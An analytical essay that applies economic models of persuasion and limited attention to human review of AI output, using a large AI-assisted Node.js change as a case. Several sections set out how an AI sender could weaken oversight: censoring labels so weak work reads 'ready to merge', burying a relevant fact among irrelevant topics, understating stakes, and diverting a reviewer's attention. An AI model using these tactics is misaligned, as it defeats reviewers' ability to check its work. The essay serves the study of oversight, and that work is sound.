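# Persuading Attention-Limited Overseers through Information Overload and Complexity

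## Background: the sender, the reviewer and the cost of reading

Persuasion through information overload means steering a decision through the amount, difficulty or arrangement of the material the decision-maker has to read. None of the material has to be false. This matters for AI oversight because a person often makes the final decision on what an AI system produces, such as a code change, a report or a plan of action, but cannot read all of it closely. Economists studied the problem well before it came up in AI oversight, with judges, shoppers and managers as the decision-makers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

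Every case involves a sender, who produces material and gains from its acceptance, and a reviewer, the person who must accept or reject it. The sender here is usually an AI system. The reviewer may have a lot to read because the sender piled up material on purpose, or because training shaped an AI system's output to win approval, without the system planning to overwhelm anyone. The job may also simply be large, as appears to be the case in the example that follows.

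### A change of 14,000 lines

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the web browser. Over Christmas 2025 Matteo Collina, a member of the project's Technical Steering Committee, started building a virtual file system for it, which holds files only in memory and which programs can treat like a disk. His account, *Why Node.js needs a virtual file system*, published by Platformatic, the company he co-founded, puts the proposed change at almost 14,000 lines in 66 files. He writes that work of that size would normally take months. He did it as a holiday project because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled the tedious parts, while he kept to planning the architecture, designing the interface and reviewing every line. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) later put the change at about 19,000 lines in 100 files.

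Two maintainers approved the change. Joyee Cheung, whom Collina calls the most thorough reviewer, questioned him about the security of the operation that attaches the virtual files to the real file system, and pointed out an internal function that the change should not have made public. Stephen Belanger asked what it means for security that one such call can redirect file access for a whole running program. Someone reading 14,000 lines might easily never get to questions like these, and their approval would look the same whether they had read every line or a tenth of them.

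Fedor Indutny, a long-time contributor, started a petition to keep AI-generated code out of the core of Node.js, arguing in part that reviewers cannot adequately verify machine-written code at this scale. Node Weekly (2026), a newsletter, summarised the Reddit discussion as largely favourable to AI but hostile to any change of more than 10,000 lines. *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)* (du Hamel, 2026), the release notes of 24 June, lists a "minimal" version of the file system, which entered through a separate pull request. Later release notes list new guidelines on AI for contributors and a documented limit on open pull requests.

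Nothing here suggests that Collina meant to overwhelm anyone. He announced the size of the change and his use of AI, and he thanked the reviewers for taking on a big job. But a reviewer with limited time must still decide about lines she has not read, whatever the sender intended.

The reviewer's default is the decision she makes if she learns nothing more. She either rejects unread material (reject-by-default) or accepts it (accept-by-default). The economist Petra Persson calls these the opt-in and opt-out rules in her model of overload. A reviewer's own default can differ from the project's formal rule. A software project typically keeps a change out until someone approves it, which is reject-by-default, but a maintainer who trusts the contributor may approve the change without reading it, which is accept-by-default in practice. Much of what follows depends on which default the sender faces.

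### Persuasion when reading is free

The standard economic model of a sender who wants a particular decision comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) and leaves out attention. Its result is surprising enough that a numerical example helps.

A prosecutor wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), and the law requires him to report its full outcome honestly. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, because guilt is less likely than innocence, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovered the truth.

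The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is less accurate in a particular way. Suppose that it points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three out of every seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and all 30 get the incriminating result. Of the 70 innocent, 30 get it too. The judge therefore faces 60 incriminating results, half of them correct, and her belief after seeing one is

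$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.7} = 0.5.$$

When the probability of guilt is exactly one half, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she does what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor doesn't lie and the judge makes no mistake in reasoning, yet she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

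Correct reasoning constrains the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's possible later beliefs average out to her initial one. Here she ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor benefits from having the judge acquit only when she is certain of innocence, since every guilty defendant is then convicted. He also gives her just enough evidence to make her willing to convict, because convincing her further would not help him.

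Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, called Bayesian persuasion, also applies to a coding agent that chooses which tests to run and then reports the results faithfully, but two of its assumptions limit the fit. First, the sender must commit to the investigation in advance and cannot hide the outcome, which is a strong assumption about anyone reporting on their own work. Second, the judge takes in the result without effort. She knows how the investigation worked, observes what it found and applies Bayes's rule, whether the finding is one word or four hundred pages long.

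The default decision matters even in this model. The prosecutor gains from informing the judge because she acquits by default, so evidence of innocence leaves him no worse off and evidence of guilt may lead her to convict. If she convicted by default, he would gain nothing from any investigation. Likewise, a sender who cares only about acceptance gains nothing from informing a reviewer who accepts by default.

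*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) lists several laboratory experiments on the model but describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as quite sparse, with health-insurance quality scores as one of the few applications. So the prosecutor is best taken as a benchmark for how selecting evidence can influence a reader with unlimited attention, which real reviewers don't have.

### Attention as a cost

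Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that information consumes its recipients' attention. Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it, and as an exercise he told friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them with their reading time included. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the passage at length.

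Simon also argued that a machine or new department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A coding agent that turns a short request into 14,000 lines for review does badly by that standard, even if the code is good.

Simon gave no unit for measuring the cost of attention. The economist Christopher Sims supplied one in papers of 1998 and 2003, borrowing from the mathematics of telecommunication. His theory of rational inattention assumes that people choose what to attend to by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of processing information. So a person who skips a page may have judged correctly that it was not worth her time. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) combines rational inattention with Bayesian persuasion. In its model, the information a sender makes available sets only an upper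 limit on what the reader learns, because the reader can ignore some of it.

The unit rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, entropy is how surprising the answer to a question will be on average. If the possible answers have probabilities $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, it is

$$H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k.$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. An item that is good with probability 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20 nats, because the answer is nearly always the same. A question with a certain answer has an entropy of zero.

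Mutual information measures how much reading tells the reader about the question. It is her uncertainty beforehand minus the uncertainty that she expects to have left afterwards:

$$I = H(\text{before}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{after})\right].$$

The attention cost in most models is then $\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the cost per nat. Matějka and McKay explain in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that if a reader learns by asking yes-or-no questions, this cost is proportional to the number of questions she expects to need.

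In Sims's 2003 version, as Matějka and McKay describe it, the reader has no cost per nat but can take in only a fixed amount of information. For a single decision, the choice of version hardly matters, because a binding limit acts like a cost per nat. The versions differ when circumstances change. A reader who faces a cost per nat can read more when the stakes rise and stop altogether when the benefit no longer justifies the cost. A reader with a fixed capacity can run short of attention but has no reason to save it, so she uses all of it whenever the information has any value to her.

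Whether a real reviewer has a fixed capacity for reading or weighs reading against other uses of her time probably depends on the job. A reviewer who must clear a queue by Friday is closer to the first case, while one who can go home when she likes, or turn to her own work, is closer to the second.

### The reviewer who stops reading

Suppose an AI system submits items of work, 95% of which are good. The reviewer gains 1 by accepting a good item, loses 4 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by rejecting. If she could not read the items, she would accept whenever more than 80% of them were good, because at 80% the expected gains and losses cancel. At 95% her default is therefore to accept, which earns her 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 per item on average.

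How much should she read? Matějka and McKay solve the general problem, in which a person faces several actions and can investigate their payoffs in any way she likes at a price of $\lambda$ per nat. Her best strategy makes her choose action $i$ with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}},$$

where $v_i$ is what the action really pays in the case at hand and $P_i^0$ is how often she takes it over all cases. The rule has two ingredients. The exponentials pull her towards the action that is actually best, and they pull harder when attention is cheap. The weights $P_i^0$ pull her towards what usually works. As $\lambda$ rises, the facts of the case count for less and habit counts for more.

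Write $p$ for the overall probability that she accepts. The rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p}, \qquad \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{p\,e^{-4/\lambda}}{p\,e^{-4/\lambda} + 1 - p}.$$

It remains to find $p$. Matějka and McKay's second condition says that, for any action she sometimes takes, the fraction in the choice rule without its leading weight must average to 1 over all cases. Rejection pays 0, so its exponential is 1, and the condition for it becomes

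$$\frac{0.95}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p} + \frac{0.05}{p\,e^{-4/\lambda} + 1 - p} = 1.$$

At a cost of 1 per nat, the solution is $p \approx 0.939$. With this value, the two formulas give acceptance rates of 97.7% for good items and about 22% for bad ones. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are bad, and she accepts about 11 of those. She also rejects about 22 good ones.

Once the effort of reading is counted, the reviewer does best by letting a fifth of the bad work through. Her reading removes about 0.10 nats of uncertainty per item, half of the initial amount, and leaves her with a net payoff of 0.785 per item. Reading until she was certain would take 0.199 off her payoff and leave her with 0.751, barely more than the 0.75 she gets without reading.

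Now raise the cost to 2. The condition has no solution with $p$ between 0 and 1, and that is the mathematical sign that she has stopped rejecting anything. To find where this happens, replace 0.95 with a general share $q$ of good items and let $p$ rise to 1, the point where rejections vanish:

$$q\,e^{-1/\lambda} + (1-q)\,e^{4/\lambda} = 1.$$

Solving for $q$ gives the share above which she accepts everything unread:

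$$q^* = \frac{e^{4/\lambda} - 1}{e^{4/\lambda} - e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

For $\lambda = 1$ this is 53.598 / 54.230, or about 0.988. For $\lambda = 2$ it is 6.389 / 6.783, or about 0.942. A share of 0.95 lies below the first threshold and above the second. So she reads at a cost of 1, and at a cost of 2 she accepts every item without looking, including all 50 bad ones in each thousand. The same calculation for other costs gives this picture:

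| Cost per nat | Bad items accepted | Good items accepted | Accepts unread if the share of good items exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 99.2% | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 22% | 97.7% | 0.988 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 98.3% | 0.965 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.942 |

Reading loses much of its protective value well before the reviewer stops reading. At a reading cost of 1.5, she still reads a little but already lets through two thirds of the bad items. She stops reading entirely at a cost of about 1.82.

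Each threshold is also the probability that an item accepted after reading is good. At a cost of 1, that probability is 0.988, and a rejected item is good with probability 0.364. These are the two beliefs worth reading to reach at that cost. Like the judge's beliefs, they must average out to the reviewer's starting belief, so reading makes sense only if she starts between them. At a cost of 2, the two beliefs move closer together, to 0.942 and 0.571. A reviewer who starts at 0.95 is then above the range and accepts everything unread, while one who starts below the range rejects everything unread.

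Improving the sender therefore increases safety less than one would expect. Suppose the share of good items rises from 95% to 99% while the cost of reading stays at 1. The reviewer's confidence that an item is good is now above 0.988, so she stops reading. About 11 bad items in 1,000 got through before the improvement, and 10 do now, because the loss of her checking offsets almost all of the gain. A sender that wanted to get a particular bad item past her would now find it easier, though she is behaving sensibly given what she knows.

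Higher stakes offset a higher cost of attention. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all payoffs by some number has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the cost of attention by that number. If a good item is worth 2 and a bad one is worth −8, the reviewer who faces a cost of 2 goes back to reading and catches 78% of the bad items, just as she did at a cost of 1 with the original stakes. A sender can therefore also weaken review by making an item look less important than it is.

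A longer queue makes the reviewer miss more bad items if her capacity is fixed. With the capacity she chose to use at a cost of 1, about 99 nats for 1,000 items, she behaves as before. If the queue then doubles, she has to spread that capacity over 2,000 items, and the share of bad items she lets through rises from 22% to about half. She still reads every item a little, however, and never waves everything through. A reviewer who instead faces a cost per nat would read each item in the longer queue as before and work twice as long. Her screening fails when the cost per item rises.

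These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model assumes that the reviewer knows the share of good items, which a sender may have good reason to hide. It also assumes that she can ask any question about an item, at a cost that depends only on how much uncertainty the answer removes. A real code reviewer has to open a file and start reading, and can't choose to remove exactly a tenth of a nat of uncertainty about whether a change is safe. Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on the form of the cost. A different form would move the thresholds. The conclusion that a reader may rationally stop at some finite cost seems more robust, since it requires only that the first bit of useful reading costs more than it is worth.

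### Where the size of a document comes in

The worked example does not account for an item's length. Uncertainty about whether the item is good has an entropy of 0.20 nats whether the item has ten lines or 14,000, so a reviewer who could ask that question directly would spend the same attention on both. Length matters only if it increases the attention needed for each useful nat or adds things that she has to process before she can answer.

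Lipnowski and colleagues separate two kinds of model on this point. In their own, the reader pays to learn about the state of the world, which suits someone analysing available data. In Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, she pays to find out what the message is. If $S$ is the state of the world, $X$ the sender's message and $M$ what the reader takes in, the information that she has to pay for splits into two parts:

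$$I(X;M) = I(S;M) + I(X;M \mid S).$$

Part of the reader's effort goes into learning about the world. The rest goes into following variation in the message that has nothing to do with the world, such as which of a hundred equivalent ways of saying something the sender chose. The sender therefore has some control over how much effort reading takes. Bloedel and Segal take this into account to work out what a sender should disclose to an inattentive reader, both when the sender's and reader's interests agree and when they don't.

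In the Node.js case, the reviewers who asked about security had to search thousands of lines, which repeated familiar file operations in several variants, for the few places where the change touched the rest of the system. They needed a lot of attention for each useful nat, even though each line may have been easy to read. A document can be demanding because of its volume, length, complexity or opacity, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Volume is the number of separate facts or items, many of which may be true but irrelevant. Length is the number of words or lines used to convey a given content. Complexity is how hard the thing under review is to evaluate, even when it is described clearly. Opacity is how hard the description is to understand because of its wording or layout, even when the thing described is simple.

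## What a sender with other goals tells an inattentive reviewer

Bloedel and Segal model what a sender who expects the reviewer to take in only part of a message would disclose. What the sender discloses depends on whether they want good decisions or just want acceptance.

### The model

Accepting an item is worth $s$ to the reviewer, where $s$ may be negative, and rejecting it is worth 0. The sender first commits to a reporting rule, which sets the probability of each message for each value of $s$. The reviewer knows the rule and decides how closely to read before she sees the message. Her decision sets how likely each message is to leave her with each possible impression, which Bloedel and Segal call a perception. Then the message arrives, she forms her perception, and she accepts or rejects the item. The effort of reading is proportional to the mutual information between message and perception,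 so a sharper impression takes more effort.

The sender gets $\alpha + \beta s$ from each accepted item. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, it wants exactly the decisions that benefit the reviewer. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it wants every item accepted, whatever the item is worth. The reviewer alone bears the effort of reading, so even a sender that shares her goals wants her to read more carefully than she chooses to.

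Her best response takes the same form as Matějka and McKay's choice rule. After a message that implies an average value of $x$, she accepts with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{P e^{x/\lambda}}{P e^{x/\lambda} + 1 - P},$$

where $P$ is her acceptance rate over all items and $\lambda$ the cost per nat. This probability is never exactly 0 or 1 if she reads at all, so any message sometimes fails to register.

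In ordinary Bayesian persuasion, the sender needs no messages except recommendations, because it can replace any message with a recommendation of the action that message would lead to. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, point out that a recommendation alone is not enough when attention takes effort, because the reader would sometimes ignore it.

### Verdicts and details

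Suppose that 1,000 items await review at a cost of 1 per nat. Of these, 500 are good and worth 2 each, 250 are slightly bad and lose her 2 each, and 250 are very bad and lose her 8 each. The average item loses 1.5, so she rejects anything she hasn't read. The sender can choose among three sets of labels, and she knows what each label covers. The formula then gives these results:

| Labels | Good items accepted | Slightly bad accepted | Very bad accepted | Payoff per item | Payoff less effort |
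|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good", "bad" | 423 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| "Good", "slightly bad", "very bad" | 431 | 25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| "Acceptable" (good or slightly bad), "very bad" | 324 | 162 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The second set of labels only adds true and relevant detail to the first, yet she accepts about ten times as many bad items. When the label just says "bad", she loses 5 on average by accepting such an item, so she reads carefully enough to almost never mistake it for a good one. Once the labels separate the two kinds of bad item, she still takes care to avoid the very bad ones but takes less care with the others, where a mistake does her little harm. A fully attentive reviewer would accept exactly the 500 good items under either set, so the sender gains from the extra detail only because attention takes effort.

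A sender that shares the reviewer's goals prefers the plain verdict, which leads to better decisions (0.83 against 0.81). A sender that wants acceptance prefers the detail, because the reviewer then accepts 456 items instead of 425. The third set is better still for this sender. It hides the slightly bad items among the good ones, and the reviewer accepts 486.

The same contrast appears when items can take any value. For a sender that shares the reviewer's goals, a message is worth $x\,p(x)$. If good and bad items mirror each other, so that $P = 1/2$, this curve bends upwards for values within about $2.4\lambda$ of zero and downwards further out. The sender gains by splitting one message into several where the curve bends upwards, and by merging several into one where it bends downwards. Merging starts somewhat closer to zero than $2.4\lambda$, because the sender can gain by merging an item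 just within that distance with many beyond it. So the sender gives a plain verdict in clear-cut cases and details in close ones, where acceptance and rejection are worth nearly the same.

The benefit comes from cases of medium importance. Merging them with the most important cases makes the reviewer read them as carefully as if more were at stake. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* explains that this increases her total attention and improves her decisions. In the example above, she uses 0.45 nats per item with the two-way verdict and 0.40 with the three labels.

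For a sender that wants only acceptance, the value of a message is $p(x)$. This curve is S-shaped, bending upwards where the reviewer mostly rejects and downwards where she mostly accepts. The sender therefore gives details about the bad items and merges the good ones. This argument holds $P$ fixed. Bloedel and Segal stress that the reviewer's whole response shifts with the reporting rule, but in their full solution the sender still details the bad items and merges the good ones. Bloedel's example is an online retailer that maximises revenue by giving shoppers distracting detail, so that they buy more low-quality products.

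Detail does not imply bad intent, however. Once her effort is counted, the reviewer is better off with three labels than with the two-way verdict (0.40 against 0.38). If those were the only options, a sender that cared about her time as much as she does would choose the three labels, and so would one that only wanted acceptance. Her employer might prefer the verdict, because employers bear the consequences of a reviewer's mistakes but perhaps not the effort of her reading.

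The case for a well-meaning sender to withhold anything also depends on the reviewer being able to save effort. Bloedel and Segal show that if she has a fixed capacity for attention and no other use for it, a sender that shares her goals should always disclose everything, since she can ignore what she doesn't need. So a reviewer who will spend the whole week on her queue regardless should want all the details from an honest AI system, while one who stops when reading no longer seems worthwhile may make better decisions if she gets less information.

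### Getting the reviewer to read at all

A sender may reveal more to an inattentive reviewer than to a fully attentive one, whether or not it shares the reviewer's goals. If it does share them, the reason is that a fully attentive reviewer would need only the verdict, not details on close cases.

A reviewer's reluctance to look at evidence can also make a sender with other goals provide better evidence, as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example shows. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. His investigation leads the judge to convict all 30 of them and 30 innocent defendants, so she reaches the right verdict 70 times. She would also be right 70 times if she acquitted everyone, so she would ignore the investigation if following it took any effort. Suppose that effort is as bad for her as five wrong verdicts per 100 trials. The prosecutor then has to offer at least 75 right verdicts,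 so he can incriminate no more than 25 innocent defendants. He gets 55 convictions instead of 60.

*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models this decision to look. The reader chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which is the probability that she takes in the message. If she doesn't, she acts on what she believed before. The sender wants her to accept but doesn't know how burdensome she finds effort or how good an item has to be before she prefers it to her alternative.

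If the distribution of that standard has a single peak, "upper censorship" is optimal for the sender. Under this policy, the sender reveals the exact quality of every item below some threshold and reports only that the rest lie above it. An AI coding agent following this policy would describe serious defects precisely and call everything else "ready to merge", whether excellent or barely adequate. The label persuades the reviewer because the excellent items raise the average quality of the group.

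Dall'Ara describes Bloedel and Segal's solution for a sender that always wants acceptance as an upper censorship too, but for a different reason. Acceptance looks random to the sender in Bloedel and Segal's model because the reader's perception is noisy, and in Dall'Ara's because some readers don't look and readers' standards differ.

Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Dall'Ara proves that the threshold is higher when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, so the sender reveals more. The result relies on better information making effort more worthwhile, which Dall'Ara concedes may hold only locally, for instance because of information overload. If a longer report makes the reviewer less likely to open it, a sender who wants to be read has a reason to say less.

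Competition between senders can also lead them to reveal information. Jain and Whitmeyer (2019), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study a reader who must pick one of two senders, each of whom wants to be picked. When investigating takes enough effort, she does best to investigate only one sender, because a sufficiently good or bad impression of that sender settles the choice. If the sender she planned to investigate holds something back, she can investigate the other instead, so neither gains by withholding information. She can end up with as much information as she would have chosen for herself.

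This might help someone choose between two AI systems' solutions to the same task. It helps less with deciding whether to accept either one, because the result doesn't apply when rejecting both is too attractive.

### When the reviewer can investigate for herself

A code reviewer can run the program as well as read the sender's message about it. Matysková's 2018 working paper, *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, models this kind of checking. The reader sees the sender's message at no cost and can then acquire more information at a cost per nat. The working paper led to a later article with Montes.

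In a simple case with the judge's payoffs, a reader who loses 1.5 in payoff for each nat of information she acquires investigates further whenever her belief is between about 34% and 66%. If the prosecutor leaves her at 50%, as he did before, she will investigate, and the result may go against him. He does best by giving her better evidence that brings her straight to 66%, where she no longer wants to investigate. She therefore never investigates, but the possibility that she could reduces his convictions from 60 to about 45 per 100 trials.

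Matysková shows that making investigation easier never hurts the reader when there are two possible states and two actions, but can hurt her when there are three actions. In one example, the reader gives the unlikely state a 10% chance. She can choose a default action worth 0.9 in the likely state, an opposite action worth 1.5 in the unlikely state, or a safe action worth 0.7 in either state. The first two are worth nothing in the wrong state. The sender gains nothing from the default action and would most like her to take the opposite one by mistake.

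If the reviewer can't investigate, the sender has to raise her belief in the unlikely state to 47% before she takes the opposite action. The sender finds this worthwhile, and her average payoff is 0.857. If she can investigate at 1.5 per nat, the sender has to raise her belief to 59% to get the same action. It settles for the safe action instead, which requires only 28%, and her payoff drops to 0.828. She doesn't investigate in either case, so the whole loss comes from the sender giving her less informative evidence. A maintainer who can merge a change, reject it or ask for revisions also has three actions, so giving her better tools may not always leave her better informed.

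Matysková also considers a test that takes a fixed amount of effort and has a fixed accuracy, which seems closer to running a test suite. When the sender wants the reader to use the test, it tells her just enough to make the test barely worth running, so the effort cancels out the whole benefit. The reader is best off when the test takes an intermediate amount of effort.

### How well the assumptions fit an AI system

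Even when the sender and the reader share goals, it matters whether the sender can commit in advance to how it will report. Bloedel and Segal find that without this commitment, the sender can credibly convey at most whether to accept. The sender wants the reader to pay more attention than she would choose to, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much is at stake. She knows this and discounts what it says about the stakes. If an AI coding agent calls every fix critical, she learns nothing from the label, even if the agent is right about which fixes to merge.

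An AI system may stick to one rule more reliably than a human contributor, since the same trained model can handle thousands of items and its operator can impose a fixed report format. But the model may still decide case by case what to put in a free-form summary, and a format doesn't stop it from treating high-stakes work differently from routine work. It is therefore reasonable to assume commitment for fields that a fixed set of tests fills in, but not for an agent's own account of what it did. Linhares and Monte (2025), in *Strategic Obfuscation*, study a firm that chooses how hard its product information is to process, and find that it may let buyers learn some of that information to keep sales up while still leading them to make mistakes. That firm seems closer to an agent that decides how to lay out its work without committing to a rule in advance.

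These models also assume that the reader knows the sender's rule, which protects her a good deal. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example sees the third set of labels but believes "acceptable" means "good". She then accepts 95% of the items with that label, and 237 of the 250 slightly bad ones get through, up from 162. A reviewer can learn an AI system's habits from its track record, but only as defects come to light, and an update to the system can suddenly change the rule. The models therefore probably understate what a sender can get past a reviewer who is new to it.

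The use of entropy to measure effort fits real reviewers worst. With the two-way verdict, the reviewer in the example misses 77 of the 500 good items even though the label on each is a single word. Real reviewers can read one word without error, and they spend their effort finding out whether it is true. Lipnowski and colleagues model the effort of learning about the world rather than about the message, which better describes a reviewer checking an agent's evidence. Dall'Ara models the effort of exposure, which the reviewer spends even if the message turns out to be empty, and this better describes the decision to open the report.

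Measuring attention by entropy also makes filler harmless. A reader modeled this way spends attention on differences in wording only if she chooses to, and Bloedel and Segal show that a message matters only through the average value it implies. A real reviewer, however, has to read at least some of a passage to find out that she could have skipped it. Their model can therefore explain how relevant detail misleads an inattentive reviewer, but not why sheer length does. Bloedel notes that under some other measures of attention, a sender can gain by complicating the language even when the information stays the same.

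## Volume: hiding what matters among true but irrelevant details

Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, builds a model around the effort of finding out what can be skipped, a factor Bloedel and Segal leave out. In Persson's model, a sender can hide an unfavourable fact by surrounding it with true but irrelevant ones.

### Sorting before studying

In Persson's model, the reader handles information in two steps. She first receives cues, short and truthful signals of whether a topic deserves her time, like a heading or the subject line of an email. Cues take some effort both to send and to read. She then chooses a few topics to study properly. Persson limits the reader to two topics because a split second of attention to each of a hundred would teach her nothing. The results hold for any fixed number.

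A reader can study a topic and still not understand it. She is more likely to learn what an item is worth if she pays more attention and if the sender tries harder to explain it. A sender who doesn't want to be understood can leave her to work it out alone.

### Many senders competing for one reader

Overload can arise even when every sender wants to be read. Suppose many senders each propose something different to a reader who rejects by default. A few proposals are strong and the rest are weak. Persson asks what happens as cues become easier to send.

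When cues are very expensive, nobody sends any. When they are somewhat cheaper, only senders with strong proposals send them, so the reader can pick any two of the proposals she receives without reading the cues. At a lower price, weak proposals arrive too, and she has to read cues to find the strong ones. If 10 proposals are strong, she has to read about nine cues on average to find one among 100 proposals, and about 91 to find one among 1,000. At some point reading is no longer worth the effort, so she picks two at random and almost always gets weak ones.

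Persson calls this information overload, in which the reader receives more, processes less and ends up worse off. This claim goes further than Simon's point that information uses up attention, because attention could become scarce without the reader getting worse at deciding where to direct it. Overload arises because each sender ignores how sending its own cue affects everyone else. If one sender owned all the proposals, it would send cues for only two strong ones. Overload also removes the reward for good work, because a strong proposal no longer has a better chance of being picked. A maintainer with a queue of AI-written contributions may face this problem, since AI has made contributions much easier to send.

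Persson cites experiments from the 1970s in which Jacoby and colleagues gave shoppers varying amounts of product information. Shoppers given a lot of it were worse at picking the best product, and past a certain amount, they spent less time on the information. Persson also cites a Swedish pension reform that offered savers 456 funds. A third of them made no choice and ended up in the default fund. Overload seems a likely reason, as Persson says, but some savers may have trusted the default.

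### One sender with a duty to disclose

Persson's other overload result, Proposition 3, concerns a single sender and a reader who accepts by default. One topic bears on whether the item is good, and the sender can raise any number of topics that don't. The sender would rather not mention the relevant topic, because studying it could only lead the reader to reject the item. If a law requires the sender to disclose it, the sender complies but adds irrelevant topics. As cues become easier to send, it adds more, until the reader decides just as she would have without the law.

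If there are $N$ irrelevant topics and she picks two topics at random, she finds the relevant one with probability

$$\frac{2}{N+1}.$$

This is 20% for $N = 9$ and 2% for $N = 99$.

She can do better by reading cues until she finds the relevant topic, but only up to a point. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who gains 1 from accepting a good item and loses 4 from accepting a bad one. If 95% of items are good, she accepts by default, and catching the bad ones is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per item. Suppose that reading a cue costs her 0.01 and that studying the relevant topic always reveals the truth. With $k = N + 1$ topics in all, Persson's formula puts the average number of cues she reads at $(k+1)/2$. Sorting is therefore better than picking at random as long as

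$$0.2 - 0.01 \times \frac{k+1}{2} > 0.2 \times \frac{2}{k}.$$

This stops being true at about 37 topics. In 1,000 items, of which 50 are bad, the results are:

| Irrelevant topics | Chance of finding the relevant one at random | What she does | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | Reads cues | 50 |
| 29 | 6.7% | Reads cues | 50 |
| 39 | 5% | Picks at random | 2 or 3 |
| 99 | 2% | Picks at random | 1 |

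A moderate amount of padding gains the sender nothing. With 29 irrelevant topics, the reviewer still catches every bad item, although sorting uses up about three quarters of the benefit. With 39, she catches almost none. Persson proves that the sender will therefore either add no padding or add enough to make her give up on sorting. A person who has to write the padding by hand might not bother, but an AI system can easily produce 40 true but irrelevant observations about a code change, so the effort is unlikely to deter it.

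Persson's main example is bank fees. The Pew Health Group found that the ten largest American banks disclosed the terms of their checking accounts in documents with a median length of 111 pages, and that none put the key information about fees on one page. Persson therefore suggests that the law may need to regulate the form of a disclosure as well as its content. The length doesn't prove that the banks meant to hide their fees, since cautious lawyers could also have produced documents this long.

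The formula probably underestimates expert reviewers, who don't choose what to check at random. The maintainers who questioned the Node.js file system first looked at the operation that attaches it to the real file system, because they knew such a change was likely to cause trouble there. The formula fits better when the reviewer doesn't know the field or isn't familiar with the kind of work the sender has done.

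### Why the default decides the tactic

If the reviewer rejects by default, the sender instead wants her to find the relevant information, because she accepts an item only if she learns something good about it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 items are good, which is too few for her to accept them all unread. If each item comes with only the relevant topic, she accepts all 700 good ones. If the sender adds 99 irrelevant topics to each item and she reads two topics at random, she accepts only 14 on average.

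Persson's sender therefore raises few topics with this reviewer and explains them well. It also chooses the topics most likely to make a good impression, so a short, clear submission may not be candid.

The switch between the two tactics is abrupt. In the example, the reviewer's default changes when 80% of items are good, so a sender whose items are good 79% of the time should explain them as clearly as it can, while one at 81% should put no effort into explaining them. An AI system whose only goal is acceptance may therefore lose its reason to be clear as it earns trust.

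Padding can be interesting to the reader. Persson's 2013 version of *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* includes a sender who diverts attention from an "inconvenient" topic by raising another that the reader cares about. The sender will do this even if it takes some effort and the sender has no stake in the other topic. A coding agent could, for example, start a discussion of naming conventions with a maintainer who has strong views on them, leaving her less time to review the code that handles passwords.

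### Should a reviewer treat a flood as bad news?

A sensible reviewer who gets a hundred topics where one would do ought to become suspicious. If she refuses whenever this happens, flooding her won't work. The argument needs four premises:

- The sender knows whether the relevant fact is favourable.
- Senders with favourable facts make them easy to find.
- The reviewer can tell that a submission is longer than the job requires.
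- She can refuse it without losing much.

If all four are true, only senders with something to hide will send floods, and she should refuse every flood. Economists have long argued, similarly, that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out.

Persson avoids this conclusion by assuming that the sender doesn't know whether the reader will like what she finds. The sender floods her with detail anyway, because she already intends to accept and further study could only lead her to reject. Good and bad items then arrive with the same amount of padding, so she learns nothing from the amount. This assumption is realistic for a coding agent that can't tell whether its change contains a security flaw, but not for one that has seen a test fail and has to report it. The objection has much more force in the second case.

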